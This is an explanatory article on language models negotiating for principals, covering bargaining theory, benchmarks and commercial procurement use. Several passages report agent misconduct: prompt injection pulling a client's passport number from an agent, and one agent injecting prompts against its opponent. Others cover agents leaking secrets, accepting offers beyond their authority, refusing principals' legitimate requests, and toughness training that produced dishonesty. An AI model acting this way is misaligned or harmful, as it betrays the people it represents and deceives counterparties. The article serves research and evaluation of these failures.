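# Language models as negotiators and drafters of agreements

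## Negotiation and the language models that take part in it

Negotiation is a search for an agreement that every party prefers to walking away. People negotiate over used cars and treaties, and until recently they did nearly all of it themselves, sometimes through a lawyer or a broker. Since 2023, researchers have had general-purpose language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, bargain with each other and with people. Some companies now let this kind of software negotiate routine terms with suppliers.

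A language model predicts which words are likely to follow a given text, and it writes by adding one likely piece at a time. Its developers train it first on a very large body of text and then on examples that teach it to follow instructions. None of this is specific to bargaining. The model becomes a negotiating agent when someone has it exchange offers and messages for a principal (the person, company or state it acts for) and gives it a mandate, meaning instructions on what to seek, what to avoid, what to keep secret, and how far it may commit the principal.

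An agreement made this way goes through five stages. The principal writes the agent's instructions, the agent bargains, and a person or a model drafts the agreement. The law then determines whether the text binds the principal, and finally someone must check that the parties did what they promised. A failure at a late stage can undo earlier work, since an excellent price is worth little if the contract is void or the goods never arrive.

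### The message loop

Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, had two models haggle over the price of a balloon. Each model received the rules in plain words and the goal of selling high or buying low. The researchers fixed the opening lines, an asking price of $20 and a first bid of $10, so that any sensible deal would fall in between. A program then passed each model's message to the other, along with the whole conversation so far, until the talks ended. The models need no memory of their own between turns because the program supplies the transcript each time.

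It can be difficult to tell when a negotiation has ended. Fu and colleagues used another model as a moderator to read the latest exchanges and label the negotiation as ongoing, a deal, or no deal. It recognised deals more reliably than failures, and the researchers had to collect its mistakes by hand and add corrected examples to its instructions. Such mistakes hardly matter when models are bargaining over a balloon, but with real money at stake, one would not want a contract to depend on whether a program classifies "I could live with $16" as an acceptance.

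Later designs therefore separate the conversation from the formal offer. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on exercises from business-school negotiation courses, two agents write freely to each other for up to six rounds. If they agree, each separately records the terms in a fixed format, and a program checks that the two records match before calculating what each party has gained.

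An agent receives its mandate as text, and differences in that text alone can make agents behave quite differently. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The organisers merged each entrant's text with a standard description of the exercise, which included a reminder that the agent could walk away.

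### What there is to divide

The theory of negotiation starts with that option of walking away. Each party has something it will get if the talks fail, which Roger Fisher and William Ury named the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, in 1981. Suppose a woman is selling a used bicycle. A dealer across town offers $45, but taking the bicycle there would cost her $5, so her BATNA is worth $40. That makes $40 her reservation value, the worst terms she should accept from anyone else. A buyer who can find an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $70 also has a reservation value, which is the most he should pay, $70.

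The prices between $40 and $70 make up the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both parties prefer to walking away. At $55, the seller gets $15 more than her alternative would bring, and the buyer pays $15 less than he otherwise would. Each gain is that party's surplus, and this price splits the total surplus of $30 equally. At $65, the seller's surplus is $25 and the buyer's is $5, but the total is still $30. When price is the only issue, bargaining can only move surplus from one side to the other, which negotiators call value claiming.

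The zone may also be empty. If the buyer could get his other bicycle for $35, no price would suit both parties, and the right result would be no deal. An agent that made a deal anyway would have made an irrational one, meaning that it leaves a party worse off than walking away. When a study or a vendor reports a high rate of agreement, those agreements are successes only if there were terms that suited both parties.

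Zhu and colleagues put the same ideas in a general form. Write ω for a possible agreement (a full list of terms), u_i(ω) for what it is worth to party i, and b_i for what party i's BATNA is worth. Then

- the surplus of party i is s_i(ω) = u_i(ω) − b_i;
- the total surplus of two parties is P(ω) = s_1(ω) + s_2(ω);
- the share of party i is p_i(ω) = s_i(ω) / P(ω).

The zone of possible agreement contains every ω that gives all parties a positive surplus. If no concession elsewhere could make a term acceptable to a party, that term has a value of minus infinity for that party. Value claiming raises p_i, while value creation raises P and usually requires more than one issue to negotiate.

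A job offer shows how a trade can increase the total surplus. Suppose an employer and a candidate have settled on a salary that gives each of them a surplus of 10 units. An early start would be worth 8 to the employer but would reduce the candidate's surplus by 2, perhaps by shortening her holiday. If she agrees to it, her surplus falls to 8 and the employer's rises to 18, so the total goes from 20 to 26. She has no reason to agree for nothing, but if the employer adds pay that is worth 5 to her and costs the employer 5, they end at 13 each. The total rises by 6 because the employer gains 8 from the early start and the candidate loses 2, while the extra pay only affects how they divide the total.

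Any extra pay between 2 and 8 would leave both sides better off, so the trade has its own zone of possible agreement, within which they can haggle. This makes creating value awkward. Neither side knows the other's numbers, and they can discover the trade only if one of them says what an early start means to them. But a candidate who says it would hardly bother her weakens her case for asking for 7. A negotiating agent faces the same difficulty, and a mandate to "get the highest salary" is no guide to handling the start date.

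### From bargaining dialogues to general models

Programs that bargain are older than language models. The classic ones worked only with numbers, as *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) recounts, whereas a language model can also give reasons for its price and try to persuade the other side. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to train a model to learn language and bargaining together. They paid people online to negotiate how to divide small sets of books, hats and balls, and collected 5,808 of these conversations. Each player had private point values for the items, which added up to 10. They then trained a neural network to predict, word by word, what a person with given values would write next.

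The network wrote fluent English but bargained poorly. It gave in too easily, averaging 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. The researchers then let it practise against a fixed copy of itself, with points as the reward. They also had it plan each message by drafting ten candidates, simulating five ways the rest of the conversation might go after each, and sending the one with the best expected score. This version outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2. But it reached agreement in only 57 percent of conversations, compared with 77 percent for the version trained only by imitation, because people often preferred zero points to giving in to a partner that kept repeating its demand. Its average was no better than before because the failed negotiations offset its gains in the deals it made.

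He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, found a different problem with learning everything at once. When they trained a network on words and rewarded it for a good price, its language became so repetitive that three sentences made up 82 percent of everything it wrote. They therefore separated the choice of move from its wording. A parser reduces an incoming message to a bare move, such as "propose, price 150". A manager picks the next move, and a generator finds a sentence to express it. For example, the manager might settle on $50 for a bicycle, and the generator would add that the bicycle is brand new.

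The researchers took real advertisements from Craigslist and paid workers to play buyer and seller in 6,682 conversations. People bargained over more than price. In one conversation, a ten-year-old television listed at $275 went for $225 with free delivery, a small trade like the one in the job example. Separating moves from wording kept the language sensible, but a manager trained purely for price still conceded too little. It got its target price whenever it reached a deal, but it reached one only 22 percent of the time. A simpler hybrid, which learned the type of move from people but set its counter-offers by splitting the difference, reached a deal 75 percent of the time and still did better on price than the human players.

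Commercial use began before this research had matured. Fortune (2021) reported on Pactum, a company whose chatbot negotiated contracts for large corporations, including Walmart. Martin Rand, a co-founder, had taken Harvard's negotiation course and set out to automate at least one side of a negotiation. By 2022, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart was using the system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have renegotiated individually.

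In the same year Cicero, a system that played the negotiation game Diplomacy, joined a language model to a separate planning program. General models came next, and they needed no special bargaining data. The balloon experiment of 2023 used unmodified versions of GPT-4, Claude and several others, and gave them only written rules. Some could not bargain competently. A model from the company Cohere, playing the seller, refused $10 for the balloon and then named $8 as its lowest price. The stronger models bargained competently from the rules alone, and researchers moved from asking whether a program could hold such a conversation to asking how good the resulting deals were.

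### Commercial use in 2026

Most of the commercial use is in procurement, where companies buy from their suppliers, and the word "autonomous" covers very different arrangements there. Revilla and Saenz, who have studied such systems for more than six years, sort them in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) by what the software may do on its own. Assisted software drafts terms and flags risks but sends nothing outside the company. Semi-autonomous software can accept pre-approved clauses or change a price within set limits. Fully autonomous software closes the deal itself, within guardrails.

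Walmart is the best-documented case of the last kind. Revilla and Saenz describe how its system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, and Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that it also negotiates payment terms and price discounts. The chip maker AMD lets contract software mark up non-disclosure agreements on its own. Other companies keep people more involved. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, and Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies running AI negotiators at scale with binding terms. That may well be true of all three, but the description doesn't distinguish software that closes a deal from software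 that brings one to a person for signature.

It is also not always clear how much of this work language models do. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) calls the Walmart system a deployment of language-model agents, but it cites Pactum's own product page for this, and Walmart began using Pactum before general models were used as negotiators. Walmart's early results are evidence that suppliers will bargain with software, but they are little evidence of how well a present-day model bargains. A teaching case from Thunderbird, the management school at Arizona State University, reports savings and higher supplier engagement in the Walmart and Maersk pilots, but also trouble maintaining relationships with suppliers who wanted personal contact.

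Individual sellers have also taken part in trials with real goods. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that answers buyers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China, where many sales fail because the seller is not online to reply. As in the 2018 design, the tasks are separated, with one component extracting the buyer's price, another choosing a move, and a language model writing the message. The agent also picks a persuasive tactic at random from a list, which includes hinting that the item may soon be gone. Thousands of sellers tried it. In the researchers' evaluation, GPT-4o judged whether each conversation had ended in a sale, and the success rate was 69 percent for the full system and 55 percent for a plain model. Adding only the price extractor to the plain model raised the rate to 68 percent, so most of the improvement came from tracking prices.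 In Project Deal, an experiment at Anthropic, employees' agents traded the employees' real belongings without human intervention.

The largest figures come from the companies that sell these systems. Pactum says it has more than 50 large enterprise customers with $55 billion of spending, and it reports over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell and typical cost reductions of 1 to 7 percent. It also says that 82 percent of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred the software to a human negotiator. Vertice (2026), which sells an agent for buying software, announced $500 million of spending across more than 4,000 negotiations. These dollar totals measure purchases made through a system, not savings, and even a real saving does not show what a human buyer would have got from the same supplier.

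Vendors have a fair answer to that last point, which is that most of these contracts had no human buyer. In an October 2026 interview reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话*, Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement company Lio, argued that large companies used to ignore purchases under $50,000 because nobody had time to negotiate them. He said that even an imperfect agent therefore carries almost no risk, because it beats not negotiating at all. His own customers are more careful than this argument suggests, and none begins with full autonomy. The agent proposes each step and a person approves it, and the customer raises the limit from thousands of dollars to tens or hundreds of thousands as trust grows.

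They have reason to be careful, because an agent that can accept bad terms can do worse than not negotiating. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models over a supply contract, deliberately leaving out the approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off that surround commercial systems. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 percent of cases, the middle tier in 0.6 percent, and the strongest in none. Keil's argument therefore holds for an agent that cannot accept anything worse than the existing offer. With a weak model, ensuring this requires an external check that computes the profit on a proposed contract before anyone is bound by it.

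## Acting on a principal's instructions

People who negotiate for others have long owed legal duties to those they represent. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, applies five of these duties to language models, taking them from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on representatives. The first is loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit. The agent must also stay within the authority it has and keep the principal's confidences, and it owes candour and diligence. Reaching a deal is not on the list, and an agent could close every deal and still fail in all five duties. (Whether the law holds a principal to what software agreed is a separate question.)

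### Finding out what the principal wants

People delegate to save effort. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who study AI agents as market participants, describe the choice to delegate as a trade between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. This limits how long a briefing can be, since someone who needs an hour to explain which terms matter to her might as well negotiate herself.

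Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns from a short briefing. Employees at six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. An agent then tried to find each of them a book on a trading floor. (In Project Deal, an earlier trial, the intake interview also covered asking prices and negotiating style.) Participants separately ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's guess at it. The two agreed on 61 percent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent typically got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

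Anthropic called the agents' accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but an agent choosing between two books for its principal would still pick the wrong one about two times in five. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals.

Books are also an easy case. In the earlier job-offer example, the agent would have to know how much extra pay would make up for an early start, and many people have never put a number on that.

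### Putting it into a mandate

Someone then has to put the agent's knowledge into written instructions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do with a very simple mandate. The researchers collected 100 real products (motor vehicles, electronic devices and real estate) with their actual retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. They drew 50 at random for the negotiations. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 81 pairings.

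Both agents were given the retail price. The seller was also given the cost, and the buyer its budget. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest price it could, refuse anything above its budget, and keep the budget private unless revealing it was necessary. The buyer opened, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the latest price and classified the buyer's response as accepting, rejecting or continuing to negotiate.

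Each pair bargained over each product five times, with a different budget each time. The budgets were 20 percent above retail, the retail price, the midpoint between retail and the seller's cost, the cost, and 20 percent below cost. For a laptop that sells for $1,000 and cost the seller $700, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. The $560 budget leaves no zone of possible agreement.

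Buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept as soon as the seller's price fell below their budget, although their instructions told them to get the lowest price possible. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design, because a buyer with $850 for a $1,000 laptop needs a discount of at least 15 percent to stay within budget.

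When they had a large budget, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price as buyers, but the study's design can't show why. In the conversations that the researchers read, the seller often asked about the budget early, and the buyer revealed it. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted.

Part of the trouble is that the instructions give the agent a budget, which can be higher than the buyer's reservation value, the most she should pay. If she has $1,200 to spend but can buy the laptop in any shop for $1,000, her reservation value is $1,000. Her agent has the shop price too, but the only limit in its instructions is $1,200. It would probably be safer to give the agent her reservation value and a target price, and leave out her budget.

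Giving an agent the right price limit does not ensure a good deal. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a buyer's agent is given the highest price its principal would pay, and the seller always opens above it. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but the price was usually so close to the buyer's limit that the seller got almost the whole surplus. This is what one would expect if the agents stopped bargaining once the price was acceptable.

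Microsoft also compared each agent's steps with those of a simple program that gathers information, opens with a favourable offer and concedes late. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95 percent of purchases. The three newer models were diligent but still got poor prices in about 90 percent of purchases. Explicit instructions to fight for its principal raised GPT-5.4's share of the available surplus by only 12 percentage points. Agents did much better at scheduling meetings, where they knew how much their principal valued each time slot. All four models followed a good process and got a good result in more than half of those tasks.

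### Respecting limits

A spending limit is the easiest part of a mandate to write down, and the weaker models in the 2025 experiment still broke it fairly often. Zhu and colleagues give these rates for all five budgets together:

| Model | Bought above budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
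| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

Buyers went over budget only when their budgets were below the retail price. When the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, Qwen2.5-7B as the seller agreed to a loss in almost 18.5 percent of cases. Other negotiations ended in deadlock, with the buyer still asking for a lower price when the 30 rounds ran out, long after the seller had made its final offer. This also happened most often with Qwen2.5-7B, when it was a buyer with a low budget.

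In the same experiment, the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 points. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6. The researchers also compared prices across 39 negotiations that seven pairings had all completed, using two DeepSeek-R1 agents as the baseline. Weaker buyers paid 1.1 to 2.1 percent more than the baseline, and weaker sellers earned 6.9 to 14.1 percent less. Real estate raised the average price to $1.4 million, so 2 percent came to nearly $30,000.

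Newer models keep to a price limit better. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from 2025 and 2026 in everyday disputes and sales, such as refunds, medical bills, deposits and used goods. Each of the 252 situations came in seven versions, with the other side using different tactics in each. The other side was a program with fixed rules, so every model faced the same opponent. Fifteen of the models accepted terms worse than the principal's limit in 6 percent of episodes or fewer. The other two, the smallest Qwen models in the test, did so in 13 and 26 percent.

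It is harder for a model to keep to its principal's limits when people test them for fun. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a modified Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

### Keeping secrets

Most of the models in Liu's test kept to their client's limit but told the other side what it was. This happened in 2 to 80 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Even Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best performer overall, disclosed its client's limit in a dispute over an internet bill. It asked for a credit of $165 and added that its client would file a formal complaint if she could not get at least $145. The company settled at $145.

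Liu could measure the loss from such slips because once the opponent program detects the limit, it offers exactly that and never changes its offer. A careful rule-based agent captured 70 percent of the surplus that a faithful agent could have won, but adding one sentence that stated its limit reduced this to zero. Liu then inserted the same kind of sentence into the first message from each of two language models. When the models still reached a deal and had not already revealed the limit on their own, they lost about 30 points of surplus.

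These figures describe a worst case because, as Liu points out, today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. But the test counts only limits that the agent states outright, and an observant opponent can also infer a good deal from the pattern of the agent's concessions.

Revealing a confidential number is one of several ways an agent can fail its principal. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, use the example of a woman who is selling a car for $15,000 and would take $12,000, but does not want the buyer to know this or that she is keen to sell. Her agent might disclose the $12,000. It might keep that number private but accept a final offer of $11,500. It might remark that she seems pretty motivated, which weakens her position without revealing a number. Or it might say nothing wrong in conversation but write "willing to take $12k" in the advertisement.

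An agent can also fail the seller by being too careful, for example by refusing to summarize her own notes for her because they are confidential. Li and Shi tested 13 models on such cases. Nine failed in fewer than 20 percent of them, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54, 71 and 75 percent, mostly by refusing legitimate requests.

A prompt telling the agent to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger helped some of the nine better models but made the three weaker ones worse. In a separate test of 12 cases, agents with this prompt refused their own principal nine times because they mistook her for the opponent. Labelling each message with who would read the reply reduced the refusals to three.

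How much a reply gives away also depends on what a reader can infer from it. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore have a second model read the agent's reply and reconstruct the principal's private facts. Each secret i has a weight w_i of 1, 2 or 3 for how damaging it would be, and a score s_i between 0 and 1 for how much of it the second model recovered. The leakage of a reply is then

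L = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i.

Suppose a tenant's agent is hiding her maximum rent (weight 3) and the date she must move (weight 1). If the landlord's model infers the maximum rent but nothing about the date, the leakage is 3/4. Average leakage was 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 19 percent for GPT-5.5 and 58 percent for the small open model Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues also trained three small models with a reward for being useful and a penalty for leaking. Most of the remaining leaks occurred when the agent made a reasonable request and then supported it with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

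Researchers disagree about whether a model can leak less without refusing more. Li and Shi tried prompts and several kinds of training, and each time a model leaked less it refused more, or the reverse. They concluded that the trade-off is a structural limit. But when Huang and colleagues ran their trained Qwen3-4B on Li and Shi's test, wrongful refusals fell from 41.7 to 11.1 percent and leaks also fell slightly, from 12.0 to 10.2 percent. The trade-off therefore looks more like a limit of the methods Li and Shi tried than of agents in general.

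The other side can also try to extract confidential information from an agent. One of Liu's seven tactics is prompt injection, hiding instructions to a model in text that it reads for another purpose. In one episode, the counterparty's message contained a fake automated compliance check that asked for the customer's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Across the models, agents followed such instructions in 5 to 57 percent of cases. False deadlines and invented company policies barely changed how often agents breached a duty.

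### When to ask the principal

A principal can't foresee every offer, so an agent must sometimes go back and ask. Liu's mandates use two thresholds to set when it must. The seller of a bicycle might let her agent accept $60 or more on its own, require it to ask her about anything between $40 and $60, and forbid it to accept less. She might also require the agent to get her permission before releasing certain documents. Depending on the model, agents accepted an offer in the middle range without asking, or released a protected document without permission, in 2 to 23 percent of episodes.

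In 30 percent of the situations, the principal also tightened the limit at the third turn, and 13 percent of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one.

Software around the model can prevent much of this. Liu ran one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a program that blocks any binding step the agent has no authority to take, and this eliminated nearly all unauthorised agreements. The program did not prevent disclosures, because it does not read the messages. If the agent tells a landlord that its client must move by Friday, an approval rule cannot undo the disclosure. Principals would therefore be wise to withhold any secret the agent does not need.

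In Liu's benchmark, asking uses one of the agent's turns. Asking a real person takes their attention, and evidence from other kinds of work suggests that attention soon runs short. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions arise because an agent is waiting for a person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Negotiation may be less demanding, since an approval request can be a single line with a price in it. But an agent that asks about every offer saves its principal little effort, and she may start approving requests without reading them. One way to avoid this is to raise the agent's spending limit as trust grows, as Lio's customers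 do.

### Loyalty and fairness

Loyalty, obedience and confidentiality protect the principal, but they don't cover how an agent should treat the other party. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms about this. Two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers push for a client while still respecting a fair outcome, according to summaries of the report in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) and 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

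Anthropic was reportedly working on norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. Li and Shi's results suggest that the right level of wariness is hard to find. Anthropic had also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this document to a power of attorney.

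There is a good case for an agent that bargains for its principal as hard as the rules allow. When an agent concedes something out of fairness, the principal loses it and may never find out. The other side may well have its own agent to protect its interests. The agents in Microsoft's test gave away nearly all the surplus, so they were hardly too aggressive. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the 2025 competition between agents with different instructions, told the Financial Times that powerful models could bring negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. Those people would get that benefit only if the agent actually bargained for them.

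One argument for limits is that training a model to be tough can make it less honest. Li and Shi, citing Anthropic's documentation, report that the company trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, found that this contributed to dishonest behaviour, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest, but it was also easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. Unrestrained agents can also harm the other side in new ways. In one of the more than 180,000 negotiations Vaccaro has run, an agent used prompt injection to try to get private information out of its opponent.

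A principal may also lose very little when its agent shows restraint. In Project Swap, a book swap among 201 employees, half the agents were told to be ruthless and the other half were told to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Some of the cooperative agents deliberately took a book their principal had ranked lower so that nobody would go home without one. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Vaccaro's negotiations, warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. The swap had low stakes, though, and ruthlessness could have a larger advantage in a dispute over a deposit.

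An agent that pushes hard can also damage something the principal values more than the deal. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that insists on its user's favourite time for a meeting with a senior executive. The benchmark would score this as a success, but the user might be horrified.

Separating how an agent bargains from how much it asks for resolves much of the conflict. Some limits should bind every agent, whatever its principal wants. Huang and colleagues, for instance, count withholding information as loyal only if the agent remains truthful and the law does not require disclosure, as it does for earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. Within such limits, the principal should decide how much of the surplus to leave to the other side. Some people want every dollar they can get, while others would rather stay on good terms with their landlord, and an agent can't tell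 which its principal prefers unless the mandate specifies it.

Human representatives also work under external rules. Project Swap notes that American stockbrokers must look for the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. It suggests that negotiating agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the legal and policy frameworks for agents that make deals on people's behalf did not yet exist.

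## How well language models bargain

An agent can follow its mandate and keep its principal's secrets and still bargain badly. Bargaining skill is hard to score because a negotiation has no correct answer to check the result against. In the earlier bicycle sale, the seller should accept no less than $40 and the buyer should pay no more than $70. If the seller's agent gets $65, it may have bargained well, or the buyer's agent may give in to everyone. The same seller's agent might get $45 from a tougher buyer.

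The share of talks that end in a deal is the easiest score to collect, but it can be misleading. A seller's agent that accepts a first offer of $41 closes the sale but leaves its principal only $1 better off than selling to the dealer across town would. The deal rate also ignores delay. In the supply-contract study by Liang and Xu, models agreed 98.9 percent of the time, but once delay had a cost they realised only 66.2 percent of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4 percent for an ideal bargainer.

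### The first benchmarks

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early general test bed for bargaining between models. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2 bargained with each other, and GPT-4 did best overall. A model that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by 20 percent against an ordinary GPT-4, so a win rate from such a test partly measures how easily feigned desperation sways the opponents.

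*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) uses scoreable games, a format borrowed from negotiation teaching. Several parties negotiate over several issues. Each party has its own secret scores, its own priorities and a minimum score below which it must refuse a deal. After the talks, a program can calculate what each party gained, so nobody has to judge who argued well. The researchers also made some parties greedy or hostile to see whether they could manipulate the others.

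Exact scoring didn't make the results stable. Other researchers repeated the experiments with additional models and measures in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*. Citing that work, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can shift with the choice of model and software configuration, which makes studies hard to compare.

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL (2024) saw an advantage in testing models through negotiation, because the test gets harder as the opposing models improve, while a fixed exam becomes too easy. The drawback is that winning 60 percent of the surplus against 2024 models is not the same achievement as winning 60 percent against 2026 models.

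### PieArena

In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues have every model negotiate with every other and then correct the results for the circumstances. The competitive exercises are a job offer, a negotiation between a homeowner and a contractor, and a licence for an invention that still needs regulatory approval. The licence allows a trade that is easy to miss. If the inventor puts the chance of approval at 80 percent and the firm puts it at 20 percent, a $10 million bonus payable only on approval is worth $8 million to her and costs the firm an expected $2 million. Both gain if she accepts a larger bonus in exchange for a smaller payment up front.

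The 13 models in the final test are a select group. The researchers started with 326 chat models, of which 232 responded reliably. Each of these negotiated six times with a copy of itself over the sale of a site. The buyer wanted to use the site freely, but the seller would sell only if its current use continued. No price could resolve this conflict, so the right result was no deal. Only 149 of the 232 models walked away every time. Of those, 20 completed a job negotiation with several terms six times without an error. The researchers then dropped unstable models and near-duplicates, and added new releases as they appeared.

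The full data set has more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions with people, all students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In one exercise, pairs of students negotiated a job offer with each other, and each model did the same with a copy of itself. The score is the total surplus divided by the largest total that any agreement could have produced, so it measures how much value a pair created, regardless of how they split it. The 23 student pairs averaged 0.874.

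The models did this exercise with and without a scaffold. Before each message, the scaffold has the model write private notes on the offers so far and on what the other side seems to want, then a plan for the round. Each model negotiated 20 times per condition, and the averages cover only the negotiations that ended in an agreement the program could verify.

| Model | Score alone | Score with scaffold | Agreements alone | Agreements with scaffold |
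|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 19 | 18 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | 0.860 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 | 12 |

Without the scaffold, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) did significantly better than the students, and six, including both Claude models, did significantly worse. With the scaffold, none did significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mainly helps weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.5 clearly gains from it. For some others, whether it helps depends on how one treats failed negotiations, because either the quality or the number of completed deals can mislead on its own. If a negotiation without a verified agreement counts as zero, the scaffold lowers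 Grok 3's average from 0.81 to 0.72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.75 to 0.52.

#### The ranking model

To compare the models as competitors, Zhu and colleagues estimate a skill θ for each of them. Let y be the share of the surplus that goes to the first role in an exercise (say, the recruiter), played by model i against model j. The statistical model treats y as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean

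μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = (θ_i − θ_j) + γx + φ_s.

Here x is +1 if model i speaks first and −1 if model j does, γ is the effect of speaking first, and φ_s is the advantage of the first role in exercise s. If the models are equally skilled and neither the role nor the order matters, η is 0 and the expected share is one half. The spread of the curve can also differ between exercises.

Among models without scaffolds, GPT-5 had the highest estimated skill (0.222) and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 had the lowest (−0.357). With this difference of 0.579, GPT-5 could expect 64 percent of the surplus when bargaining against ERNIE-4.5. Speaking first was a slight handicap (γ = −0.109), so the first speaker could expect 47 percent against an equally skilled opponent. Role could matter far more than speaking order, as in the negotiation between homeowner and contractor. There φ was 0.470, so the favoured side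 could expect 62 percent against an equally skilled opponent, nearly as much as the best model could expect against the worst. Leaving out the corrections for role and order raised the squared error of the predictions by about a fifth.

Most of the models in the middle of the ranking are too close to separate. The ranking also changes with the type of negotiation. Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the exercises with several issues but eleventh in the haggle over price, while GPT-5 came fourth in the exercises with several issues and first in the haggle over price. A company that mainly haggles over the price of standard parts could therefore reasonably choose a different model from one that licenses inventions and has to negotiate several terms at once.

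#### GPT-5 against trained students

In one exercise, students sold a small property to GPT-5. The balanced sample has 68 deals, each dividing a surplus of $200,000. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus, about $120,600, and had a clear advantage with and without a scaffold.

However, GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. The study randomized who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the scaffold, but not the roles. In the contractor exercise, one role got 62 percent when the negotiators were equally matched, so some of GPT-5's 60 percent may have come from being the buyer, though the property exercise can't show how much.

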